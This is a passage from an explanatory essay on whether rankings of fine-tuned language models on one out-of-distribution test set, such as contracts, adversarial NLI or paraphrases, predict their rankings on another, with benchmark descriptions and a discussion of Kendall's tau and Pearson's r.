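# Do rankings of fine-tuned language models carry over from one text shift to another?

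## Fine-tuned language models, unfamiliar text and the question of rankings

A fine-tuned language model is a general model of text trained further on labelled examples to do one job, such as telling angry reviews from happy ones. Usually several models can do the same job, and people tend to score them all on a test set and choose the one with the highest score. The model is then often used on text that differs from the test set, which raises the question of whether a ranking made on one kind of unfamiliar text still holds on another.

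Training happens in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large amount of unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrain Google's model of that name on passages from books and English Wikipedia. They pick 15% of the word pieces, hide most of them, and train the model to recover the originals from the words on either side. Pretraining needs no human labels because the correct answers are already in the text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), adds a small output layer for the task, and adjusts all the parameters on labelled examples. This produces a separate model for each task.

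Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning for any result in their paper takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised machines. So a team can easily fine-tune a dozen pretrained models, at several sizes and settings, and repeat each run with a different random seed. The models the team then compares form the candidate pool.

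Researchers usually score a candidate model by shuffling the labelled examples, holding some back, and testing on those. The held-back examples are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Random splits of this kind were the norm for decades, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022). *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that a low error on such a test guarantees low error only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. Text from a different source, or produced by a different process, is out-of-distribution (OOD).

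An example is a pair (x, y) of a text and its correct label, and a test set is out-of-distribution (OOD) when P_test(x, y) differs from P_train(x, y). This joint probability is the product of P(x), the distribution of texts, and P(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given text. In the simplest case, only P(x) changes. For example, tweets replace product reviews, but praise still counts as positive. In some real test sets, P(y|x) changes too. If the annotators who labeled the test set disagree with those who labeled the training set about what counts as an insult, a model can be marked wrong for applying the rules it learned.

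The label "OOD" is also relative to the fine-tuning data. For a model fine-tuned on product reviews, Wikipedia is OOD even if the pretraining data included all of it. The label indicates little about how much a text differs from the fine-tuning data. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, note that the field has no standard definition of an OOD example, so the term covers anything from another shop's reviews to examples designed to mislead models.

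### Four tasks

In extractive question answering, the model receives a passage and a question and marks the part of the passage that answers the question. For example, given the passage "The library opened in 1931 and moved to Mill Street in 1978" and the question "When did the library move?", the right answer is "1978". The model outputs a start position and an end position, so it can only answer in words from the passage. The second date matters because, as Yang and colleagues observe, when a passage has only one date, a model can get a "when" question right by finding the date and ignoring everything else.

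Sentiment analysis classifies a text as positive, negative or, in many datasets, neutral. For example, "The kettle leaks and the shop ignores my emails" is negative. Toxicity detection identifies abusive comments. "Only a moron would vote for this bridge" and "This bridge costs too much" both oppose the bridge, but only the first is toxic.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying how a premise relates to a hypothesis. Given the premise "The nurse called the doctor before the operation", the hypothesis "The nurse called the doctor" is an entailment because it follows from the premise. "Nobody called the doctor" is a contradiction. "The operation went well" is neutral because the premise neither establishes it nor rules it out. Some datasets merge contradiction and neutral into a single label, "not entailed".

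*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes all four tasks in its benchmark suite, with one source for fine-tuning and three others for OOD testing in each task. For sentiment, a model is fine-tuned on Amazon product reviews and then tested on tweets, sentences from film reviews, and a collection of sentences that people assembled because they are hard for models. Anyone who deploys such a model is in roughly the same situation, but without a list of the sources in advance.

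### What a shift changes

Three kinds of shift recur in this literature: domain shift, adversarial examples and paraphrase shift. The example of the nurse and the doctor can illustrate all three. Suppose the fine-tuning data consist of short everyday sentences like the one in the top row.

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar example | The nurse called the doctor before the operation. | The nurse called the doctor. | Entailment |
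| Domain shift | The Contractor shall notify the Client prior to commencement of works. | The Contractor shall notify the Client. | Entailment |
| Adversarial example | The nurse called the doctor before the operation. | The doctor called the nurse. | Neutral |
| Paraphrase shift | Ahead of the surgery, the nurse phoned the doctor. | The nurse rang the doctor. | Entailment |

A domain shift changes the source or topic of the text but not the task. The contract requires the same inference as the familiar example (the rest of the sentence still holds without the "before" part), but the vocabulary and style are new. Hupkes and colleagues concede that "domain" has no precise definition; in practice it means a body of text with its own topics or style, such as fiction, letters or telephone calls.

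The adversarial hypothesis uses only words from the premise. This can mislead NLI models, which tend to treat heavy word overlap as a sign of entailment, as Li, Liu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*. Other adversarial examples come from people who keep writing examples until a live model gets one wrong, or from programs that misspell words ("comnputer"). All of these examples are in the test because models tend to get them wrong.

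A paraphrase shift tests whether a model responds to meaning when the wording changes. In the simplest case, the correct answer stays the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rewords benchmark questions while keeping their intent and the reasoning they need, so that a change in score reflects the wording and not a harder question. Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) do something similar for NLI in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*. In one premise, world leaders "gather near Auchterarder for next year's G8 summit"; in the reworded version, they "meet for the G8 summit near Auchterarder next year". The hypothesis, about the cost of security, should get the same label with either premise.

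Verma and colleagues score such a test by counting how often a model's prediction changes, because accuracy can hide the changes. If rewording turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 80 predictions have changed. Ranking models by accuracy can therefore give a different order from ranking them by consistency, even on the same sentences.

In the reverse of paraphrase shift, the wording barely changes but the meaning does. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the pair "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". By that standard, the table's example with nurse and doctor swapped also belongs under paraphrase. The categories overlap because "adversarial" describes why someone picked an example, and "paraphrase" describes what varies in it. When an adversarial test and a paraphrase test rank models alike,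 it is therefore worth checking whether both change the text in the same way.

### The question

The table shows invented accuracies, in percent, for three invented models trained for NLI on everyday sentences. The buyer has tested them on contracts. The two right-hand columns show two possible results of a later test on paraphrases.

| Model | Familiar text (ID) | Contracts | Paraphrases, order kept | Paraphrases, order reversed |
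|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 70 | 61 |
| B | 87 | 74 | 66 | 66 |
| C | 84 | 69 | 61 | 70 |

The contracts put A first, B second and C third. If the order holds, the buyer who took A has the best model for paraphrases as well. If it reverses, the same buyer has the worst one, nine points behind C. Picking a model out of a hat would have given about 66 on average, so in that case the contracts test did more harm than no test at all. Real cases mostly fall somewhere between these extremes, and the degree to which the order on one OOD test set matches the order on another is what "ranking transfer" means. (Measures of agreement between two rankings put a number on it, by comparing the models pair by pair, for instance.)

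The question matters in practice because a model can be tested on only a few of the kinds of text it will encounter in use. A company that wants a toxicity filter for its forum might fine-tune several candidates on labelled comments from a news site, and it can afford to label a few thousand tweets as an OOD test. Once deployed, the filter has to handle gaming slang, deliberately misspelled insults and politely worded abuse. The company tested on none of these, and some of them did not exist when it chose a model.

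If rankings carry over, the tweets were a reasonable stand-in for the rest, and money is better spent on one good OOD test than on five poor ones. If they don't, the company has to work out which shifts are likely and test for those, and calling a model "robust" without saying to what tells a buyer very little. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that shifts vary so much that one model can hardly cope with them all, and that it is more useful to find out where each model does well and where it fails. This gives some reason to doubt that rankings carry over, but it doesn't settle the question, because a model can be far from perfect on every shift and still be the best available on all of them.

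### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of robustness often conflate three claims: scores fall on unfamiliar text, models with higher in-distribution scores also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, and different OOD tests rank models in the same order. Only the third claim is about whether rankings carry over from one text shift to another.

A fall in average score does not determine how the models rank. In the table, the three models average 87 on familiar text, about 74 on contracts and about 66 on paraphrases. The paraphrase average is the same in both versions of that column because they contain the same three numbers in opposite order, so a buyer could not use it to choose between the models.

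The best-known claim that OOD scores rise with ID scores comes from Miller and colleagues, who worked with image models. If it held everywhere, a buyer could skip OOD testing and take the model with the best ID score. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, explain why nothing guarantees it. ID and OOD data can contain different associations between a cue and a label, so a cue that helps a model on one can mislead it on the other.

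Their example is the background of a photograph, but text has many equivalents. Li and colleagues note that annotators who need a contradiction often just negate the premise. As a result, words like "no" and "never" go with the label "contradiction" in some NLI data. The more a model relies on these words, the higher its ID score on held-out data from the same annotators. But the same reliance lowers its score on contracts, where "shall not" appears as often in sentences that follow from the premise as in sentences that conflict with it.

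Even if the rising trend holds, two OOD test sets can rank models differently when there is scatter around it. If the trend held without exception on both sets, their rankings would agree because both would match the ID ranking. But if ID scores correlate at 0.7 with scores on contracts and at 0.7 with scores on paraphrases, where 1 is a perfect straight line and 0 is no linear relation, the correlation between contract and paraphrase scores can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. Even if both correlations with ID scores were 0.9, it could be as low as 0.62.

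A wide range of model sizes in the candidate pool can make a trend look more useful to a buyer than it is. Large models beat tiny ones on everything, so a pool containing both may show a strong trend. But a buyer is more likely to be choosing among three good models that score within a point of each other on familiar text. The trend barely separates these models, so their order on unfamiliar text depends mostly on how far each one falls from the trend.

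Rankings on two OOD tests can also agree when the trend fails. If the negation habit lowers a model's scores on both contracts and paraphrases, the models that rely on it most would rank highest on familiar text and lowest on both OOD tests. A buyer who chose by ID score would pick the worst model for either kind of text, and a single OOD test, on contracts or paraphrases, would be enough to prevent that mistake.

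## Choosing the test sets

A buyer with the budget for one or two OOD tests must choose from dozens without an agreed standard. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) still describes robustness evaluation as fragmented, with no shared set of benchmarks. The best-known test sets were made in very different ways, and the value of a high score depends on how the test set was made.

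### New sources of text

Models for extractive question answering are usually fine-tuned on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, crowdworkers read Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote questions and marked the answers. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated this procedure on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods. They matched the passage lengths to the original and gave crowdworkers nearly the same task, interface and pay. Their dataset, SQuADShifts, has about 10,000 questions for each new source, plus a control set from fresh Wikipedia articles.

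These sets use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the right answer, and R is the share of the right answer's words that the model returned, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A model that returns "New York City" when the answer is "New York" has P = 2/3 and R = 1, so it scores 0.8, which papers report as 80.

On the control set, models scored within 1.5 points of their original F1 on average, so rerunning the procedure changed little. The average drops of 3.8 points on the Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon must therefore come mostly from the change in text. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, and their scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points respectively. These test sets are about as close to a pure domain shift as the field has. A high score shows that a model can do the same task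 on text from a new source, but the questions are still the kind crowdworkers write while looking at the paragraph.

The MRQA sets change much more at once. For a 2019 competition, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, converted 18 existing question-answering datasets to one format. In NewsQA, the people who wrote the questions saw only the headline and summary of a CNN article, and other people looked for the answers in the full text. SearchQA pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from Google results. Other sets come from school exams, biology textbooks and lecture transcripts. (The competition used NewsQA and SearchQA for training, but both are OOD for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD alone.)

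The conversion can also make the answer labels less reliable. Multiple-choice questions lost their options, so a passage may contain several defensible answers where the original question had one. Where a dataset gave only the text of an answer, every occurrence of that text in the passage counts as correct, including any in an irrelevant sentence. A high average over the MRQA sets is good evidence of broad ability, but it is hard to tell why a model scores low on one of them. Miller and colleagues note that even human F1 differs by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA.

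### Examples that people write to fool a model

AdversarialQA keeps SQuAD's Wikipedia passages but changes how people write the questions. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), an annotator types a question and highlights the answer, and a model fine-tuned on SQuAD immediately answers the same question. The question goes into the dataset only if the model's answer overlaps with the annotator's at 40 F1 or less. Otherwise, the annotator tries again.

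The team did this with three models: BiDAF, which predates BERT; BERT-large; and RoBERTa-large, a stronger model with BERT's design and a better pretraining recipe. They discarded any test question that none of three additional human checkers could answer correctly, and the test set has 1,000 questions for each model. The questions share fewer words with the passage than SQuAD's do, and more of them need comparison or background knowledge. They are also harder for people. A randomly chosen checker scores 78.5 F1 on the questions BiDAF got wrong and 73.7 on those RoBERTa got wrong, so a model scoring in the mid-seventies does about as well as a lay reader.

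ANLI applies the same idea to natural language inference. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model got wrong. Other people then checked the label. Round 1 used a BERT-large model fine-tuned on two standard NLI datasets, SNLI (built on image captions) and MNLI (ten kinds of written and spoken English). Round 2 used RoBERTa models that had also trained on round 1's examples. Round 3 used even stronger RoBERTa models and added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts to the Wikipedia ones, so it mixes a domain shift into an adversarial test. The three test sets have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 examples.

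For sentiment, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) built *DynaSent* in two rounds, which *Emotions are Subtle* (2021) describes. In the first round, they used a RoBERTa-base classifier trained on five review datasets to find naturally occurring sentences that looked hard, and people labelled them. In the second, crowdworkers wrote new sentences to fool another classifier. Five people judged each sentence, and Potts and colleagues designed the test portion so that their own best models would do no better than chance.

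A high score on any of these sets shows that a model avoids many of the mistakes that particular earlier models made. The model may still not be robust to adversaries, since someone trying to fool it might well succeed with quite different examples.

### Sentence pairs that break a shortcut

HANS and PAWS each test for a suspected flaw in models. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models rely on three shortcuts, and built HANS from sentence templates for which the shortcuts often give the wrong label. Sentences like these show how each shortcut fails.

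| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: the premise entails anything built from its words | The pilot thanked the judge. | The judge thanked the pilot. |
| Subsequence: it entails any unbroken run of its words | The pilot beside the judge laughed. | The judge laughed. |
| Constituent: it entails any complete phrase or clause inside it | If the pilot laughed, the judge left. | The pilot laughed. |

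Templates give tight control because a researcher can change the nouns and verbs while keeping the construction the same. But the resulting sentences vary little, so a thousand from one template are closer to one test repeated than to a thousand different tests. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, did very poorly on HANS, a template-based test set. A high score on HANS shows that a model doesn't use the shortcuts HANS targets on the constructions it includes, but is weak evidence of how the model will do on contracts or tweets.

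PAWS, the source of the Florida flights example, tests paraphrase identification, which means judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues made 108,463 pairs. They swapped words within sentences, using a language model to keep the result natural, which tends to change the meaning. They also translated sentences into another language and back, which tends to keep the meaning and most of the words. Human raters then judged fluency and meaning. One part of the dataset uses Quora questions and the other uses Wikipedia sentences. *ParaFusion* (2024) rates the human-labelled pairs as high quality but calls a considerable part of the rest noisy, so the labelled pairs are the better choice.

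Models trained on earlier paraphrase data scored below 40% on PAWS, and adding PAWS examples to their training raised their scores to 85%. So a high score shows attention to word order, but it may only mean that the fine-tuning data included pairs like those in PAWS. If only one candidate in a pool was trained on such pairs, it will probably rank first on PAWS whatever its other merits.

### Disguised and implied abuse

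Yuan and colleagues built AdvCivil because they wanted an adversarial set for every task in their benchmark suite, BOSS, except entity recognition, and found none for toxicity. They took comments from Civil Comments, the large collection that serves as their in-distribution data, and ran an automated attack that inserts typos and distracting sentences to mislead a classifier. Three annotators removed results that no longer made sense or no longer fitted their label, which left 823 comments. A high score shows that a classifier can handle these typos and distractions, but it is little evidence that the classifier can detect politely worded abuse.

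ToxiGen covers the polite kind. Its builders gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, example sentences about a minority group and had it write more. For part of the set, a toxicity classifier steered GPT-3's word choices towards sentences the classifier would misjudge. According to *ToxiGen* (2022), the set has over 274,000 sentences about 13 groups, balanced between harmless and toxic for each group, and people took 90.5% of a sample for human writing. Because of this balance, a filter that flags every mention of a group will be wrong on about half the set. However, people have labelled only a small part of it. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) started from a human-annotated portion, dropped rows with low toxicity scores or disagreement between annotators, and had 1,608 left.

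*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) introduced Implicit Hate, a set of real tweets that are openly hateful, hateful only by implication, or neither. A keyword filter can miss the implied kind. Yuan and colleagues test on 21,480 of the tweets and count both kinds of hate as toxic. A model that does well on both this set and ToxiGen can probably recognise hostility without slurs, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

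### How BOSS selects its sets

Most researchers have picked out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets by habit or popularity. Yuan and colleagues object that this produces tests that are too easy or too similar to the fine-tuning data, and they chose the sets for their BOSS benchmark by a written procedure instead. For sentiment, they searched three public catalogues and discarded datasets from before the 2010s, which left seven candidates.

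They chose the ID set first, and wanted it large and varied so that a model could learn the whole task from it. They ruled out DSC and IMDb because they have no neutral label, and SemEval and SST because they had fewer than 10,000 examples per label. Of the three that remained, they chose Amazon because its reviews cover 29 product categories and are more varied than Yelp's.

The second step measures how alike the datasets are. A model called SimCSE turns each text into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Yuan and colleagues average the vectors of a dataset D into a single centre c_D, and define the similarity of two datasets as 100 times the cosine of the angle between their centres:

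similarity(A, B) = 100 × (c_A · c_B) / (‖c_A‖ ‖c_B‖)

IMDb and SST, which earlier studies often used as an ID and OOD pair, have a similarity score of 84.62. Both contain film reviews, so the shift between them is small. The selection procedure allows at most one dataset per text source and gives priority to low similarity.

The third step is to fine-tune a model on the ID set, test it on every candidate, and prefer the sets where its performance drops most. For sentiment, the model was T5-large, a Google model with about 740 million parameters.

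| Dataset | Text | Source of the neutral label | Average words per test example | Similarity to Amazon | T5-large accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | Product reviews | Three stars | 55 | 100 | 90.94 |
| DSC | Product reviews | No neutral label | 130 | 86.02 | 95.63 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | No neutral label | 229 | 36.67 | 92.69 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | Three stars | 132 | 49.22 | 89.25 |
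| SST | Film review sentences | Annotators | 19 | 33.70 | 75.16 |
| SemEval | Tweets | Annotators | 20 | 24.74 | 49.90 |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | Annotators | 14 | 57.30 | 47.38 |

SST was chosen over IMDb as the film-review test set because it was slightly less similar to Amazon and much harder. The other two test sets are SemEval, chosen as the only set of tweets, and DynaSent, chosen as the only adversarial set. Both produced large drops in performance.

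Similarity is a poor guide to difficulty. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp is, yet T5-large scores 42 points lower on it. An average over thousands of texts mostly reflects their subject matter, but DynaSent is hard because of how people selected its sentences. Yuan and colleagues implicitly accept this when they waive the similarity rule for other sets made from the ID data. AdvCivil has a similarity of 95.17 to Civil Comments, and AdversarialQA has 96.29 to SQuAD. WANLI, an NLI set that GPT-3 generated on the pattern of hard MNLI examples, has 85.23 to MNLI.

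The preference for large drops can exclude test sets that are useful for ranking models. BOSS left out SQuADShifts because T5's score fell only from 93.14 on SQuAD to 89.02 there. That choice makes sense for a benchmark that has to stay difficult for years, but a test that is easy on average can still separate the candidates, and a buyer who will run a model on newspaper text needs the newspaper ranking. Choosing sets on which T5 did badly may also put T5 models at a small disadvantage against the rest of a pool.

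### When every model does well

A test set is saturated when good models make almost no errors on it. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked how many popular tests were saturated. They collected the pairings of training and test data in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022, kept 101, and fine-tuned 19 models from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly with three random seeds each. They counted a pairing as no longer challenging if at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD set.

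Fourteen pairings met that standard. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a two-label version of SST, scored 95.99 on SST and 97.45 on Yelp. A model of the same size scored 91.46 on MNLI and 90.16 on SNLI. Models still had much room to improve on other sets. Among models with at least 85% ID accuracy, the best scores on the three rounds of ANLI were 66.0, 53.5 and 49.6, and the best on the Quora part of PAWS was 50.9. The best HANS scores were 98.9 on the lexical overlap part but only 71.2 and 70.3 on the constituent and subsequence parts, so a single HANS average mixes a part that can no longer separate the best models with two that can.

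When a test set is saturated, the models' scores bunch tightly near the top, and their order changes from one random seed to the next. Suppose two models score 96% and 97% on 1,000 examples, and on 40 of those examples one model is right and the other is wrong. The higher-scoring model is right on 25 of the 40 and the other on 15. Flipping a fair coin 40 times would give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Wrong labels or contamination could also easily explain the gap.

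Gupta and colleagues' standard depends on the best of 19 models, so a test set that is "solved" by that standard may still be useful for comparing other models. Scores may vary widely among small models, for example, so a buyer comparing them should check the spread before discarding the set.

### When scores are close to chance

A test that is too hard also ranks models poorly. The T5-large that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI scores 36.19 on ANLI, where guessing among three balanced labels would score 33.3 on average. With 3,200 examples, guessing would score between about 31.7 and 35.0 in 95% of tests. The model does slightly better than that, but a pool of such models would score within a few points of one another, and their order would be mostly noise.

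On a test set with unbalanced labels, always giving the most common label scores higher than one divided by the number of labels. On ContractNLI, a set of legal contracts in BOSS, the fine-tuned T5-large scores 37.06, slightly above the one-third expected from guessing evenly among three labels. T0-3B and T5-3B, which Yuan and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, both score exactly 46.29 there, although their scores differ on MNLI. Both models probably gave every example the same label, which is correct for 46.29% of them. If so, always giving that label would beat the fine-tuned model by about nine points. Anyone using an unbalanced set should calculate this baseline before comparing models.

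Scores well below chance, by contrast, come from systematic errors. If a model scores 22% on three balanced labels, a weaker model that guesses at random will rank above it. The ranking may then be stable from seed to seed but still put the models in the wrong order for any purpose a buyer cares about.

### When the labels follow different rules

The sentiment scores in BOSS seem to reflect mismatched labels. On Amazon and Yelp, "neutral" means that the reviewer gave three stars, and T5-large scores about 90 on both. IMDb and DSC have no neutral examples, which removes the hardest label and helps explain why the model does better on them than on its own ID data. The three sets with low scores are the ones where annotators decided what was neutral. A three-star review is often mixed ("great lens, terrible battery"), whereas a neutral tweet may just report that a shop has opened. A model that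 learned the first meaning will misclassify many examples of the second, even if it handles the language of tweets well.

Those three sets also have the shortest texts, so length is another possible explanation. But Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base on full IMDb reviews, using only positive and negative labels, and it scored 91.41 on IMDb and 91.09 on single sentences from SST. Without a neutral label, moving from long texts to short ones barely lowered the score. The two studies used different models and training data, so this is suggestive at best. A buyer can test this directly by removing the neutral examples and scoring the candidates again.

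Toxicity has a similar problem. Civil Comments counts a comment as toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5, and insults qualify, while Implicit Hate labels hate. A tweet that calls a referee a moron could be toxic by the first rule and "not hate" by the second.

Automated attacks can also produce wrong labels. When Gupta and colleagues ran five attack programs on MNLI examples, GPT-4 judged that three of the five changed the true label about 40% of the time on average. (They estimate that GPT-4's judgements were wrong in 10–20% of cases.) Many apparent model errors were therefore correct answers for the altered text, so the human check on AdvCivil matters.

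The effect on a ranking is easy to work out for two labels. Let a be a model's accuracy by the rules it learned and w the share of test labels that break those rules, and suppose the two are unrelated. The model scores when it is right and the label is good, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too:

score = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w = w + a(1 − 2w)

With w = 0.2, a 10-point gap between two models shrinks to 6. If w exceeds 0.5 within a category, such as neutral, the better model scores lower there. So the signs to look for are errors concentrated under one label, a score that strong models can't exceed, and gains in one category that come with losses in another.

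### When a candidate was the opponent

Adversarial sets are biased against the model that people were trying to fool. If that was model A, the set consists of examples A got wrong, so another model B's score is P(B right | A wrong). A itself scores zero, and a model whose mistakes are independent of A's scores its ordinary accuracy. The score therefore partly measures how much a model differs from A, and a model related to A that shares its weaknesses will score badly however good it is in general.

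ANLI shows how large the effect can be. Nie and colleagues report these accuracies for two models, both fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (opponent: BERT) | Round 2 (opponent: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (opponent: RoBERTa) | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 31.1 |

RoBERTa leads by 47.6 points when writers faced BERT, but BERT leads by 3.5 and 6.7 points in rounds 2 and 3, when they faced RoBERTa. The round 2 gap is small enough to be sampling noise, but the round 3 gap probably isn't. The RoBERTa models that writers faced in those rounds had trained on more data than the one in this table, so the disadvantage extends to related models. Both BERT and RoBERTa also score below chance in rounds 2 and 3.

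The combined score hides this. It puts RoBERTa 11 points ahead, but the whole lead comes from round 1, where BERT could not score. BOSS merges the three rounds of ANLI, and it also merges the three parts of AdversarialQA, whose opponents were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. A buyer considering BERT or RoBERTa models should score each part separately and leave out any part whose opponent shares a pretrained model with a candidate. If the order of the models changes whenever the opponent does, the ranking mostly reflects which opponent was used.

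## Comparing the rankings that two test sets give

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by taking the candidates two at a time. For each pair of models, either both test sets put the same model ahead (a concordant pair) or they put different models ahead (a discordant pair). A pool of n models has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them are concordant and D are discordant, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

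Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. If one test ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the tests agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) derives a form of tau that makes published values easier to interpret. If there are no ties, τ = 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the tests agree on three-quarters of the pairs, and a tau of 0.8 means that they agree on nine-tenths.

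Tied pairs count as neither concordant nor discordant. The formula above, tau-a, leaves them in the denominator, so ties pull it towards 0. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends a variant called tau-b when ties are common. Its denominator is √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)), where n₀ is the number of pairs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on the first and second tests.

Tau is a coarse measure when few models are compared. Five models make ten pairs, so tau falls by 0.2 if one pair changes from agreement to disagreement. If the two rankings were independent, tau over n models would have a standard deviation of √(2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))), which is 0.41 for five models and 0.17 for 19. A tau of 0.4 over five models is therefore only weak evidence that the rankings are related.

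### Concurrence

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced the term "concurrence" for this kind of agreement. They define it for two benchmarks B₁ and B₂, a set of modelling approaches 𝒜 and a scoring rule EVAL:

CONCUR(B₁, B₂; 𝒜, EVAL) = CORR(P₁, P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the approaches' scores on the two benchmarks, and CORR is a correlation function, either Kendall's tau or Pearson's r. The definition includes the set 𝒜 because the concurrence of two benchmarks depends on the pool of approaches being compared.

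In this definition, an approach is an architecture plus a training procedure. Liu and colleagues train each approach separately on each benchmark's training data before testing it there. By contrast, a buyer who scores one fine-tuned model on contracts and then on paraphrases keeps the model the same and changes only the test. High concurrence with separate training supports a choice of what to fine-tune, but it doesn't show that a model fine-tuned on one source will keep its rank on another.

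Pearson's r, the other option for CORR, measures how close the scores lie to a straight line:

r = Cov(P₁, P₂) / (SD(P₁) × SD(P₂))

Pearson's r uses the sizes of the gaps between models, which tau ignores, and the two can differ widely. Suppose four good models score 80, 79, 78 and 77 on contracts and 70, 71, 72 and 73 on paraphrases, and a fifth, much weaker model scores 40 and 30. Pearson's r is 0.99, because the weak model is far below the rest on both tests. Tau is −0.2, because all six pairs of good models switch order between the tests and only the four pairs that include the weak model keep the same order. The high r would badly mislead someone choosing among the good models.

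The opposite can happen when the relation is a curve. Scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 on one test and 50, 51, 52 and 90 on the other give a tau of 1 but an r of only 0.80. (Spearman's rho, which some papers report instead, is Pearson's r applied to the ranks. It penalises a model that moves many places more than tau does.)

Pearson's r and Kendall's tau differ even when the scores follow a joint normal distribution. The expected tau is then (2/π) arcsin r, so an r of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of 0.59 and an r of 0.9 to 0.71. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, compared the two measures across pairs of general language-model benchmarks and found that r was about 0.2 higher. A threshold for "high" agreement therefore means little unless the measure is stated. As a rough guideline, Liu and colleagues treat a tau above 0.8 as high, and most pairs of human-written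 question-answering benchmarks they compared reach that level.

### How noise limits agreement

Two tests with the same true ranking will still disagree on some pairs of models, because scores depend partly on which test examples happened to be included and on the random seed used in fine-tuning. Let q be the probability that a test ranks the truly better model of a pair higher. If two tests have the same q and independent noise, the probability that they agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is q² + (1 − q)². The pair's expected contribution to tau is (2q − 1)².

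The table works this out for models whose scores each have a standard deviation of one point from run to run.

| True gap between two models | One test orders them correctly | Two tests agree | Expected contribution to tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64% | 54% | 0.08 |
| 1 point | 76% | 64% | 0.27 |
| 2 points | 92% | 86% | 0.71 |
| 4 points | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.99 |

If neighbouring models in a pool are half a point apart, tau can't be high at this noise level, however alike the two tests are. More data reduces the noise, but slowly for the closest models. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, derives the expected tau between two independent benchmarks of N datasets each. Disagreement falls exponentially as N grows, at a rate that depends only on the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

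A researcher can measure the highest tau to expect between two test sets by fine-tuning every candidate again with new seeds, scoring both batches on the same test set, and computing tau between the two rankings. *BenchBrowser* (2026) isolates the effect of chance in the choice of test examples by comparing the rankings from two random subsamples of one benchmark. If two rankings from the same test have a tau of only 0.6, a tau of 0.5 with another test is close to the highest we could expect.

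If the noise in tests A and B is independent, the expected tau between their rankings is at most √(τ_AA × τ_BB), where τ_AA and τ_BB are each test's agreement with itself. When one test is noisier than the other, this limit lies between the two self-agreements. For example, self-agreements of 0.9 and 0.5 give a limit of 0.67.

Whether to count variation between seeds as noise depends on what a team will deploy. If the team will fine-tune its chosen model again, it needs to know how the pretrained models rank on average over seeds, so a lucky seed is noise. If it will deploy the exact fine-tuned model it tested, an advantage from a lucky seed is real, and the only noise comes from which examples were in the test set.

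### Eighteen tests of one ability

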